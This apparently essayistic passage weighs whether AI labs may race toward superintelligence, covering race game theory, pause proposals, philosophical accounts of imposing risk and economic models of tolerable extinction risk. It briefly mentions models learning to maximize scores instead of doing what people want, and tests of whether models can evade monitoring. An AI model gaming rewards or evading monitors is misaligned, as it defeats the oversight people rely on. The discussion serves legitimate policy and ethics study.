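A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would soon have stolen it. The owner may be no worse off because of him, but he still has to give it back. The careful developer has a better defence, because it claims to make people safer by joining the race. If its entry cut their risk from 10% to 7.5%, most of them would probably want it to join. They would also want some evidence that it wouldn't make the other labs hurry, and the developer is a poor judge of that.

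The argument becomes less convincing when every lab uses it. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI.

Suppose the race starts with one lab that carries a 10% risk. Each newcomer is half as risky as the average lab already there, every lab is equally likely to win, and each arrival raises everyone's risk by a fifth. The first newcomer lowers the total risk to 9%, and the second leaves it there. The third raises it to about 9.5%, and the fourth raises it to 10.2%, which is higher than at the start even though every newcomer was right that it was more cautious than the others.

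### Always defecting

Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain what the companies do, but denies that it excuses them. He thinks that acting on this reasoning and on commercial incentives is anti-social, similar to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

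The best reply is that a lab can race while others do and still be willing to accept a limit that binds everyone. If it held back alone, it might lose to someone worse. Its position is conditional cooperation, which is quite different from always defecting. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause together. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a September statement in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards.

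A developer can easily say that it would stop if its rivals did. If it means this, it should say in advance what would make it stop, let others check that it has stopped, and sometimes take the first step. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks count in the companies' favour, but neither shows that the company would give up a lasting advantage.

The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because it increases the danger and encourages opponents to race too. In the table, winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth 60 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Two labs that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly. In the middle column, it rises to 20% if one lab races and 30% if both do. In the right-hand column, those risks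 are 30% and 40%.

| | Racing is less dangerous | Racing is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 76 each | 76 each |
| One races alone | 80 for the racer, 48 for the other | 70 for the racer, 42 for the other |
| Both race | 56 each | 48 each |

When racing is less dangerous, each lab gains by racing whatever the other does, but when it is more dangerous, a lab that expects the other to go slowly does better by going slowly too. It then races only because it fears that the other will. A company that warns of a very high risk therefore implies that it would slow down given little more than assurance that its rivals would do the same.

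#### Blameless people in a harmful system

A fisherman in an overfished sea may do nothing wrong by taking his usual catch while he campaigns for a quota, because others would catch the fish if he stopped.

An engineer whose resignation would hardly change the odds is in a similar position, while Altman and Amodei are more like owners of large fleets, whose support might be enough to bring in a quota. Everyone in the race could be acting reasonably and the race could still be wrong. That would be a reason for someone outside it to set a limit, which is why Russell directs his demands at governments.

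### The rival-state version

The argument is harder to answer when the rival is a state, because no authority stands above the United States and China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies a few years' lead, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. But American companies might use the extra time to race one another instead of making AI safer.

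*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That is a good answer to the fear that China would be reckless about extinction, but not to Amodei's other fear, that an authoritarian state could keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else.

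*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that has four possible outcomes. Both sides may be content to pause, or both may race. Both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up, which is the outcome Amodei fears. In the model, that last situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it runs short of chips. If so, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing may do more good than export controls. Racing makes such sharing harder, because it encourages secrecy and discourages cooperation on safety research.

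Both sides would also need a way to detect cheating. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so a speed limit would probably require inspectors inside the building.

### How a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve evasion. Work might move underground, to less cooperative countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or accusations of cheating might lead to conflict between them. Limiting a pause to the largest training runs would make evasion harder, because those runs need large data centres. Bostrom suggests that if American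 and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend such runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest centres were idle.

He also worries that a short moratorium might turn into a permanent ban, and that the system enforcing it might become totalitarian. An expiry date would help, especially if every extension needed a new vote. These worries also conflict with the worry that rivals would evade a pause, because a pause they can easily evade will not keep superintelligence from the world for ever.

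A pause might also come too early, and people who thought it pointless might then refuse another when they needed one. Badly written rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger, and a halt could cause a recession. Tying a pause to what models can do would make sense, because it would then start only when they became dangerous enough. There is less reason to worry about acting too early than there was a few years ago, since many employees of the leading companies doubt that anyone can safely release the models those companies already have.

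Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. Governments could soften the leap by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Bostrom adds that a pause would leave people exposed for longer to existing dangers that better AI could reduce. This is a real drawback, and it grows with the length of the pause.

The remaining dangers come from the campaign itself. Warnings that prove wrong could discredit the people who gave them, some activists might turn violent, and talk of AI's importance could intensify competition between countries. Companies might unite against the campaign and play down the risk. But in September 2026 the leading companies did the opposite, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down. Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by increasing funding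 for safety research.

He gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the length of the list is weak evidence that a pause is a bad idea. Racing can also lead to secrecy, military control and conflict between countries.

### The proposals for shared limits

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss what form a common limit might take. In their 30 November post, Altman and Brockman proposed a series of capability thresholds. According to Anews, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, and the main test at the first would be whether the developer could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reports.

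OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's measurements, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but noted that different companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

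Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December by publishing the equivalent figures for Claude. He praised OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his examples, which use the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss, and an index of overall capability:

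| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against going below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. He added that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximize scores instead of doing what people want. He would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He suggested that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

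Kaplan's objections are about how to measure progress and don't rule out slowing down. Even a bad measure could be useful as one of several, since a company would then have to manipulate all of them at once.

The claim that nobody can slow down looks too strong now. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight one if chip controls held back authoritarian states. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace". OpenAI's pause that month shows that a leading company can slow down alone for a while if it accepts some losses, but it may be unable to keep this up for years.

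A lasting agreement still faces obstacles. American companies could break competition law by agreeing to limit their progress, so Amodei wants the government to give them a waiver. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on standards, but mentions no limit on speed. China is not part of the accord, and neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply commits a company to stop at a specific level of capability. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did could name that level now and state what proof it would need from those rivals.

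## The case that no one may impose such a risk on others

If companies set their own limits, they still decide how much danger everyone else faces. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants governments to take that decision away from them. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that it was a total dereliction of duty for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

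Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, which is within the range Amodei has given for a catastrophe. People who play it normally risk their own lives, but Russell objects that AI companies are risking everyone's while governments that could stop them look on. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, he imagined AI's creators announcing a 25% chance of killing every person on Earth and governments answering, "Oh, go ahead, that's great."

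Russell later described a chief executive who expects governments to do nothing until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is larger and irreversible. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman also reports Russell's better news that the White House had begun to discuss rules like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

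Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. Yudkowsky has said he would call their book a success if it helped bring about "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, says such a treaty would need strict enforcement because some countries might recklessly go ahead anyway.

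*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them where inspectors could check their use. People could keep using existing AI, and the ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose some benefits of AI in the meantime and that the treaty could create some risk of authoritarian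 rule.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, hardly any moral theory would permit building it. Even in Bostrom's simplest model, the highest acceptable risk is 97%. But many people doubt their premise. Kraus (2025) treats it as unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Some people would call the gamble a good one at that level, so opponents need to explain why someone may still refuse it.

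### Wronging someone who comes to no harm

If the AI race ends well, it will have killed nobody. Could people still complain that the companies had put them in danger?

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) imagines that Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table and don't know whether it is loaded. Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens because the magazine is empty. Jones was never in real danger, but Smith still did something wrong, because any reasonable person would have thought the gun might go off. A developer who launches a system with an apparent 10% chance of killing everyone does the same kind of wrong, even if the system later proves harmless.

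Philosophers disagree about what the wrong consists of. Steigleder describes several of their answers:

- Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a harm. Passengers on an aircraft with a faulty engine are worse off than other passengers, even if they land safely.
- Stephen Perry has argued that a risk only reflects our ignorance. If a poison makes a quarter of workers ill, each worker either has the trait that makes the poison dangerous or lacks it, and those who lack it lose nothing. He still thinks people have a right against some risks, because it helps to protect them from harm.
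- John Oberdiek thinks that a risk takes away safe options. A person surrounded by hidden traps is less free to move, even if he never steps in one.

Steigleder's objection to Oberdiek's answer is that the poison takes no safe option from a worker who is immune to it. The same problem arises with AI, because a dangerous superintelligence would leave people with no safe option anywhere on Earth, but one that turned out to be harmless would have taken nothing from them. Oberdiek's account therefore has trouble explaining why it was wrong to launch the harmless one. Steigleder handles this case better by judging people on the evidence they had when they acted. On that view, a developer can't defend a reckless launch by pointing out that everyone survived.

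### The problem of driving

A right not to be harmed therefore seems to include a right not to be put at risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this the risk thesis, introducing it tentatively before criticising it. But as Nozick saw with driving, almost everything people do puts someone else at risk, so an absolute right would let any pedestrian forbid others to drive. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, warns that some principles philosophers use to protect individuals would "rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary risks.

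David McCarthy accepts the risk thesis but avoids this result by denying that the right is absolute. Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone who breaks into a cabin to save a freezing hiker infringes the owner's property rights but does not violate them, because the reason is good enough. A careful driver may likewise infringe the pedestrian's right without violating it. This distinction permits driving, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over AI, which is about which reasons are good enough.

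Another answer is to ignore risks below some fixed probability, such as one in a million. Nozick objected that a theory that treats stealing a penny as a rights violation has no obvious basis for ignoring small probabilities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that a theory of rights provides no way to choose the threshold. Small risks also add up. If a thousand companies each expose a person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, the total is about one in a thousand. But we can judge the risks that AI company leaders mention without knowing the exact threshold. Hansson reports that proposed limits for deadly risks are rarely above 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance of extinction is a thousand times higher.

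Compensation works well for some risks to property. Steigleder gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. She may do so if she would buy a new copy after a spill, but not if the book is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. A developer could not replace a lost life in this way.

Steigleder defends driving on the grounds that a careful driver can be fairly sure of not hitting anyone who follows the traffic rules, so forbidding it would restrict the driver's freedom too much. But he forbids imposing dangers that could kill a great many people, even if they seem controllable, unless there is a special reason, such as the consent of the people at risk. AI developers would have trouble even claiming control because, as Scher and colleagues note, nobody can adjust a model's internal numbers by hand to give it a particular goal.

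### How Hansson builds his rule

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk, and asks when other people may override it. He first considers the usual rule of risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it. Under that rule, a factory could endanger its neighbours to benefit customers far away.

He therefore considers a rule that the person at risk must gain more than she loses. This protects the neighbours, but it would again stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's trip across Stockholm doesn't benefit the people it endangers. If they may drive too, they and the stranger are exchanging similar risks, and all of them can benefit. Hansson then allows people to exchange different risks. Someone might live near a factory whose product she never uses, while people near another factory put up with fumes from the production of something she does use.

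A system of risk-taking can benefit everyone and still be unfair. In a society with two classes, for example, the lower class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than if it lived outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore lets people put someone at risk only as part of a shared system of risk-taking that treats her fairly and leaves her better off.

### Applying the rule to AI

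Traffic is close to a system of this kind. Most adults may drive, all drivers have to follow the same rules, and people who never drive still benefit because lorries deliver their food. The AI race fits less well because a farmer, for example, can't build a superintelligence and expose AI developers to the same risk in return.

Defenders of development could answer that AI belongs to a larger system, in which people accept the risks of chemicals, aircraft and power stations because they gain more from technology over a lifetime than they lose. But this exchange works only if losses in one place are made up elsewhere. Hansson points out that good and bad luck even out across a large number of road accidents, but the effects of a nuclear war never could. The same is true of extinction, which would end the exchange for everybody. This disagreement is about what counts as a system of shared risks,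 so more data about AI would not settle it.

Whether the race is in each person's interest is mostly a question of fact. If the risk of extinction is 10%, someone with L years left comes out ahead only if a successful AI adds more than L/9 years, or an equivalent improvement in quality of life. That is one year for a person with nine years left, about 4.4 years for someone with 40, and almost eight for a child with 70. Nobody knows whether AI will deliver gains this large or whether 10% is the right figure. Russell says engineers at the companies have told him the risk is 60 or 70%, while Sarah Erfani, a researcher on the same panel in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

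The answer also depends on what we compare the race with. Suppose that a successful AI would give the child 30 extra years, and that a few years' delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. She can expect 70 years without AI, 90 if developers race, and about 95 if they wait. The race works to her advantage compared with no AI, but to her disadvantage compared with waiting. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not say which comparison to make. Steigleder is stricter about dangerous practices that continue for a long time, and accepts them only if they prevent greater dangers that people could not avoid in any safer way. If slower development could deliver the same cures with less danger, the race would fail his test.

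Extinction would fall on everyone, so the demand for fairness mainly concerns how people would share the benefits if AI succeeded. That involves factual questions, such as whether new medicines would reach the farmer's village, and the moral question of how large a share developers owe the farmer for the danger.

Hansson's rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Ordinary risk analysis only requires showing that a risk is acceptable overall, but Hansson wants reasons for exposing each particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith. Since she starts with a right not to be put at risk, uncertainty about the facts counts against the developer. Applied too literally, this would again rule out ordinary activities, because no carmaker could prove that cars benefit everyone. It seems more reasonable to ask for proof about groups of people in broadly similar positions, such as poor farmers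 or healthy children, but the companies have not provided it.

### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from a similar concern for individuals. In his theory, contractualism, an act is right only if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only for their own sake, and we can't add up their complaints. Rüger (2018) illustrates this in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. However many people would get a headache, none of them has as strong a complaint as Ann.

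What counts as a complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will suffer. Johann Frick discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die.

Frick judges the vaccines ex ante, by each child's prospects when the choice is made. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child and the safe one only 8. Every parent thinking only of her own child would therefore choose the risky vaccine. The doctor can tell even the family of a child who dies that the choice was in that child's interest at the time.

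In his earlier work, Scanlon judged such cases ex post, by what actually happens to people. About a thousand children will almost certainly die from the risky vaccine, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On this view, the doctor should use the safe vaccine. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

Defenders of AI development would prefer the ex ante version, under which nobody has a complaint if AI improves every person's prospects, even if it ends up killing them. But Bostrom's simplest model shows only that AI could improve people's prospects on average. A child who would get little from AI still has a complaint. Someone who judges ex post would start from the possible outcome in which everyone is dead and no one has gained anything that could justify the loss.

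Rüger raises a serious objection to Frick's version. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars. If a scarred life is worth 9.5 out of 10, contractualists say that you should save the person in the ordinary box. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's version therefore implies that you should let him kill someone to spare the rest their scars, merely because you can't see who it is. The same reasoning would support the plan from the LessWrong discussion to kill 97% of people for the sake of the rest, as long as a lottery chose the survivors.

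Other philosophers have looked for a middle way. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes reducing the weight of a complaint only when the harm is objectively a matter of chance, not when we merely don't know the facts. The hostage in the ordinary box would then keep a full complaint. This could matter for AI, because a finished system may already be safe or unsafe before anyone switches it on. If it is unsafe, the developer's "10%" describes only the developer's ignorance, and everybody has a full complaint against the launch. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would instead count both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under.

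### A million separate risks and one shared risk

An example shows how far these views can differ. Suppose a new technology would give each of a million people one extra day of healthy life. In one version, each person runs an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of being killed. In the other, there is a 1-in-100,000 risk that all million are killed together. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. If everyone has 40 years left, the risk shortens each person's life by about three and a half hours on average, much less than the day gained.

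With independent risks, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. With the shared risk it is 99.999%.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this difference matters even to people who judge ex post. In her example, a philanthropist can either cure ten dying patients or pay for research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster killing a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. If the risks were independent, he could tell the ten patients that about fifty other people would die without the research. Because the risk is shared, almost certainly nobody would die without it, so he can't tell them that. Curran therefore reduces each possible victim's complaint in proportion to how unlikely the disaster is, and concludes that he should cure the patients.

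She is writing about whom to help, but we can apply the same reasoning to someone who creates a risk:

| View | A million independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's expected gains and losses | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ex ante contractualism | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ex post, reducing complaints about unlikely outcomes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ex post, with every possible death at full weight | Forbidden | Forbidden |

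By Curran's reasoning, the independent risks are wrong because about ten people will almost certainly die so that others can gain a day. With the shared risk, each person can complain only of an expected loss of three and a half hours, which is less than the day gained. Oddly, this permits only the risk that could kill the whole group. Giving every possible death its full weight would avoid that result, but it would forbid almost everything, since nearly any activity could kill someone.

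Reducing complaints in this way helps AI developers much less than it might seem. Curran stresses that the complaints in her example are weak because the research changes each person's risk so little. But if a developer creates a 10% risk of extinction, a person with 40 years left to live loses four years on average. That person has a strong complaint even if we consider each person separately.

### The people who will die without AI

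Defenders of development can turn this whole approach around. People who are dying now have complaints too, and theirs may be stronger.

Suppose a patient has one year to live but would have 40 if an AI succeeded, while a healthy child has 70 years left and would gain nothing. At a 10% risk of extinction, a launch raises the patient's life expectancy from 1 year to 36 and lowers the child's from 70 to 63. The patient therefore loses 35 expected years if the launch is delayed, and the child loses 7 if it goes ahead. Strict contractualism is meant to protect individuals from gambles, but because it compares only individual complaints, it can support this launch even against the complaints of a billion such children, until the risk reaches about 35%. Some contractualists would let the children's complaints add up if a loss of seven years is serious enough compared with 35.

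Hansson describes a similar choice about a gas leak in a factory. A manager can send in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. On average the gas would kill ten people, but Hansson thinks the manager might reasonably refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put one person in so much danger. A defender of development could say that the terminally ill are in the repairman's position. But the manager would be sending the repairman into danger, whereas AI developers did not make the patients ill.

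We can test whether this difference matters by keeping the probabilities the same. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients. One will certainly die without it, and the other has a 10% chance of dying without it. She gives it to the first, and few people would blame her if the other died. Now suppose only one patient is dying, and she can save him only by making a drug whose fumes have a 10% chance of killing a healthy neighbour. The neighbour faces the same risk as the second patient, but most people would say the doctor needs his permission.

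Letting someone die is therefore morally different from exposing someone to a new danger, but the difference isn't absolute. An ambulance driver may speed to save a life, although this slightly endangers other people. Steigleder allows this as long as the driver keeps the extra danger under control. He also concedes that in an emergency, a very good chance of saving many people might justify a smaller uncontrolled risk to others, but he rejects this as a permanent practice. Defenders of launching superintelligence could reply that 170,000 deaths a day are an emergency and that the launch is a single gamble rather than a permanent practice.

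The moral difference between endangering people and letting them die matters less if AI could achieve more. Suppose that a year of life lost to a developer's gamble counts ten times as much as a year lost to disease. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 77%. If a successful AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, it falls from 33% to about 5%. Someone who expects enormous benefits can therefore accept that endangering people is worse and still favour a very dangerous launch.

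Defenders also reply that most of the people AI endangers are people it might save. For an eighty-year-old who hopes for a cure, the developer is more like a surgeon than like the doctor with the fumes. But surgeons also need permission, and a healthy child who would gain little is in the same position as the neighbour.

Governments can't excuse themselves by saying they merely let the companies take the risk. Steigleder argues that states have a duty to protect people whose rights others put at risk, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life in human rights treaties. Both arguments support Russell's charge, though *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also points out that AI can help protect people's rights. A government that banned all medical AI would fail its sick citizens. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using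 existing AI but would hold back any cures that need more powerful AI.

Steigleder thinks governments should do too much rather than too little against catastrophic dangers, unless the precautions carry catastrophic dangers of their own. A ban on superintelligence might carry such dangers. The draft treaty provides for members to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary, and trying to stop one that belonged to a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

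## How large a risk would be worth taking

Scher and colleagues would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction, while a risk of up to 97% is acceptable in Bostrom's simplest model. Economists' estimates of the highest tolerable risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Most of the differences come from assumptions about how much people gain by getting richer, how much a year of life is worth, and whether AI would help people live longer, and have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

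### What faster growth is worth

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and doubles about every 40 years. With it, consumption might grow by 30% a year and double in less than two and a half years, but the AI might also kill everyone at once. The planner assigns death a value of zero and discounts the future at 3% a year.

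If p is the probability of extinction, W0 is total welfare without the AI and W1 is total welfare if the AI succeeds, the planner goes ahead when

(1 − p) · W1 > W0

so the limit on p is 1 − W0/W1. It depends enormously on risk aversion, which in these models means how fast extra consumption loses its value. With risk aversion of 1, the limit is about 45%. At 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer, it is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (One passage in their paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table expresses it as a proportion, 0.0028, and their discussion converts it correctly.) At 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

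With risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so people always have a lot to gain from further growth. With risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so all the later doublings together, even if they continued forever, would add no more than the first. Welfare then has a ceiling, and people already close to it would be risking everything for almost no gain.

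How close people are today to the ceiling on welfare depends on where the welfare scale starts. Growiec and Prettner put zero welfare at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Their results are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times that minimum, as if they consumed $47,000 a year and could survive on $1. At risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the greatest welfare they could reach. At 2, they would have 99.998% of it.

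These assumptions also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption if risk aversion is 1.5, and about 47,000 years if it is 2, far more than people's behaviour suggests. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the value at about six years of consumption, because US policymakers use figures that imply a year of life is worth around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The last column of the table uses his value in Growiec and Prettner's model and leaves everything else unchanged.

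| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The limit still falls as risk aversion rises, but the extreme caution disappears. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the answer is very sensitive to risk aversion is therefore well supported, but their figure of 0.28% is much less so. They advise caution because economists estimate risk aversion from ordinary choices about money and work, and nobody knows whether those estimates also describe how people feel about extinction.

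Oddly, discounting also makes the planner willing to accept certain extinction if it comes late enough. At risk aversion of 1.5, it must come at least 196 years after the AI takes control. With 3% discounting, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. At risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept extinction after only 42 years. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should also distrust the 45% limit, which rests on the same assumptions.

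Patience can raise or lower the risk a planner would accept, depending on risk aversion. When the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the largest risk worth taking rises from 45% to 88% at a risk aversion of 1, because growth can keep adding welfare forever. At a risk aversion of 1.5, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%, because a patient planner sees little point in hurrying when ordinary growth would eventually make people rich.

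### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones, whose paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, first considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year until people switch it off. It is worth running until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. At risk aversion of 1, this takes 40 years. By then there is a one-in-three chance that people have gone extinct, but if they survive, they are 55 times as rich. At risk aversion of 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so the best time to stop is after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

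If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best policy changes from 40 years of AI to none, even at risk aversion of 1. The growth rate divided by the risk is then only five, which is less than the six that a year of life is already worth. The best policy therefore depends on small differences in a number that Jones calls "completely made up."

The model also assumes that there is no growth without AI. Tom Houlden drops this assumption in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. If the economy grows 2% a year whenever the AI is off, the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% or, because it also delays growth, lowers it by around 0.4%.

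Jones's second model is closer to Growiec and Prettner's. In it, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or, in the most extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. The danger comes once, at the start. But AI may also cut the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
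|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At risk aversion of 3, infinite wealth raises the limit by less than one percentage point, while longer lives raise it by almost 25 points. A second car is worth less than the first, but in Jones's model an extra year of life keeps its value, and extinction would also take away years of life. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would exactly offset a 50% chance of death. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, so 100 years of life expectancy count as 50 and 200 years count as about 67. Longer life alone therefore gives a limit of 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, and economic growth adds the rest.

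Without discounting, and with Bostrom's much larger gain in life expectancy, the same calculation gives his limit of 97%. With Jones's 1% discount, the limit would be 69%. Growiec and Prettner's main results are so low partly because they exclude the benefit of longer lives. If AI also halved the yearly chance of death, their limit at risk aversion of 2 would rise from 0.001% to between 12% and 17%, depending on whether their 3% discount already allows for ordinary deaths.

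For anyone with risk aversion of 2 or more, then, the case for taking a risk above 10% depends on better medicine and very little on greater wealth. If less powerful AI delivered the same medical advances, superintelligence would add mostly wealth, and the largest risk worth taking would fall towards the values in the first column of the table.

Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can raise the limit if AI extends lives. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all future generations would live longer too. But this compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could develop the same medicine more safely fifty years later, most of those generations would still have it, and only the people who died in the meantime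 would lose by waiting. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many readers would want a lower limit because they think extinction is worse.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

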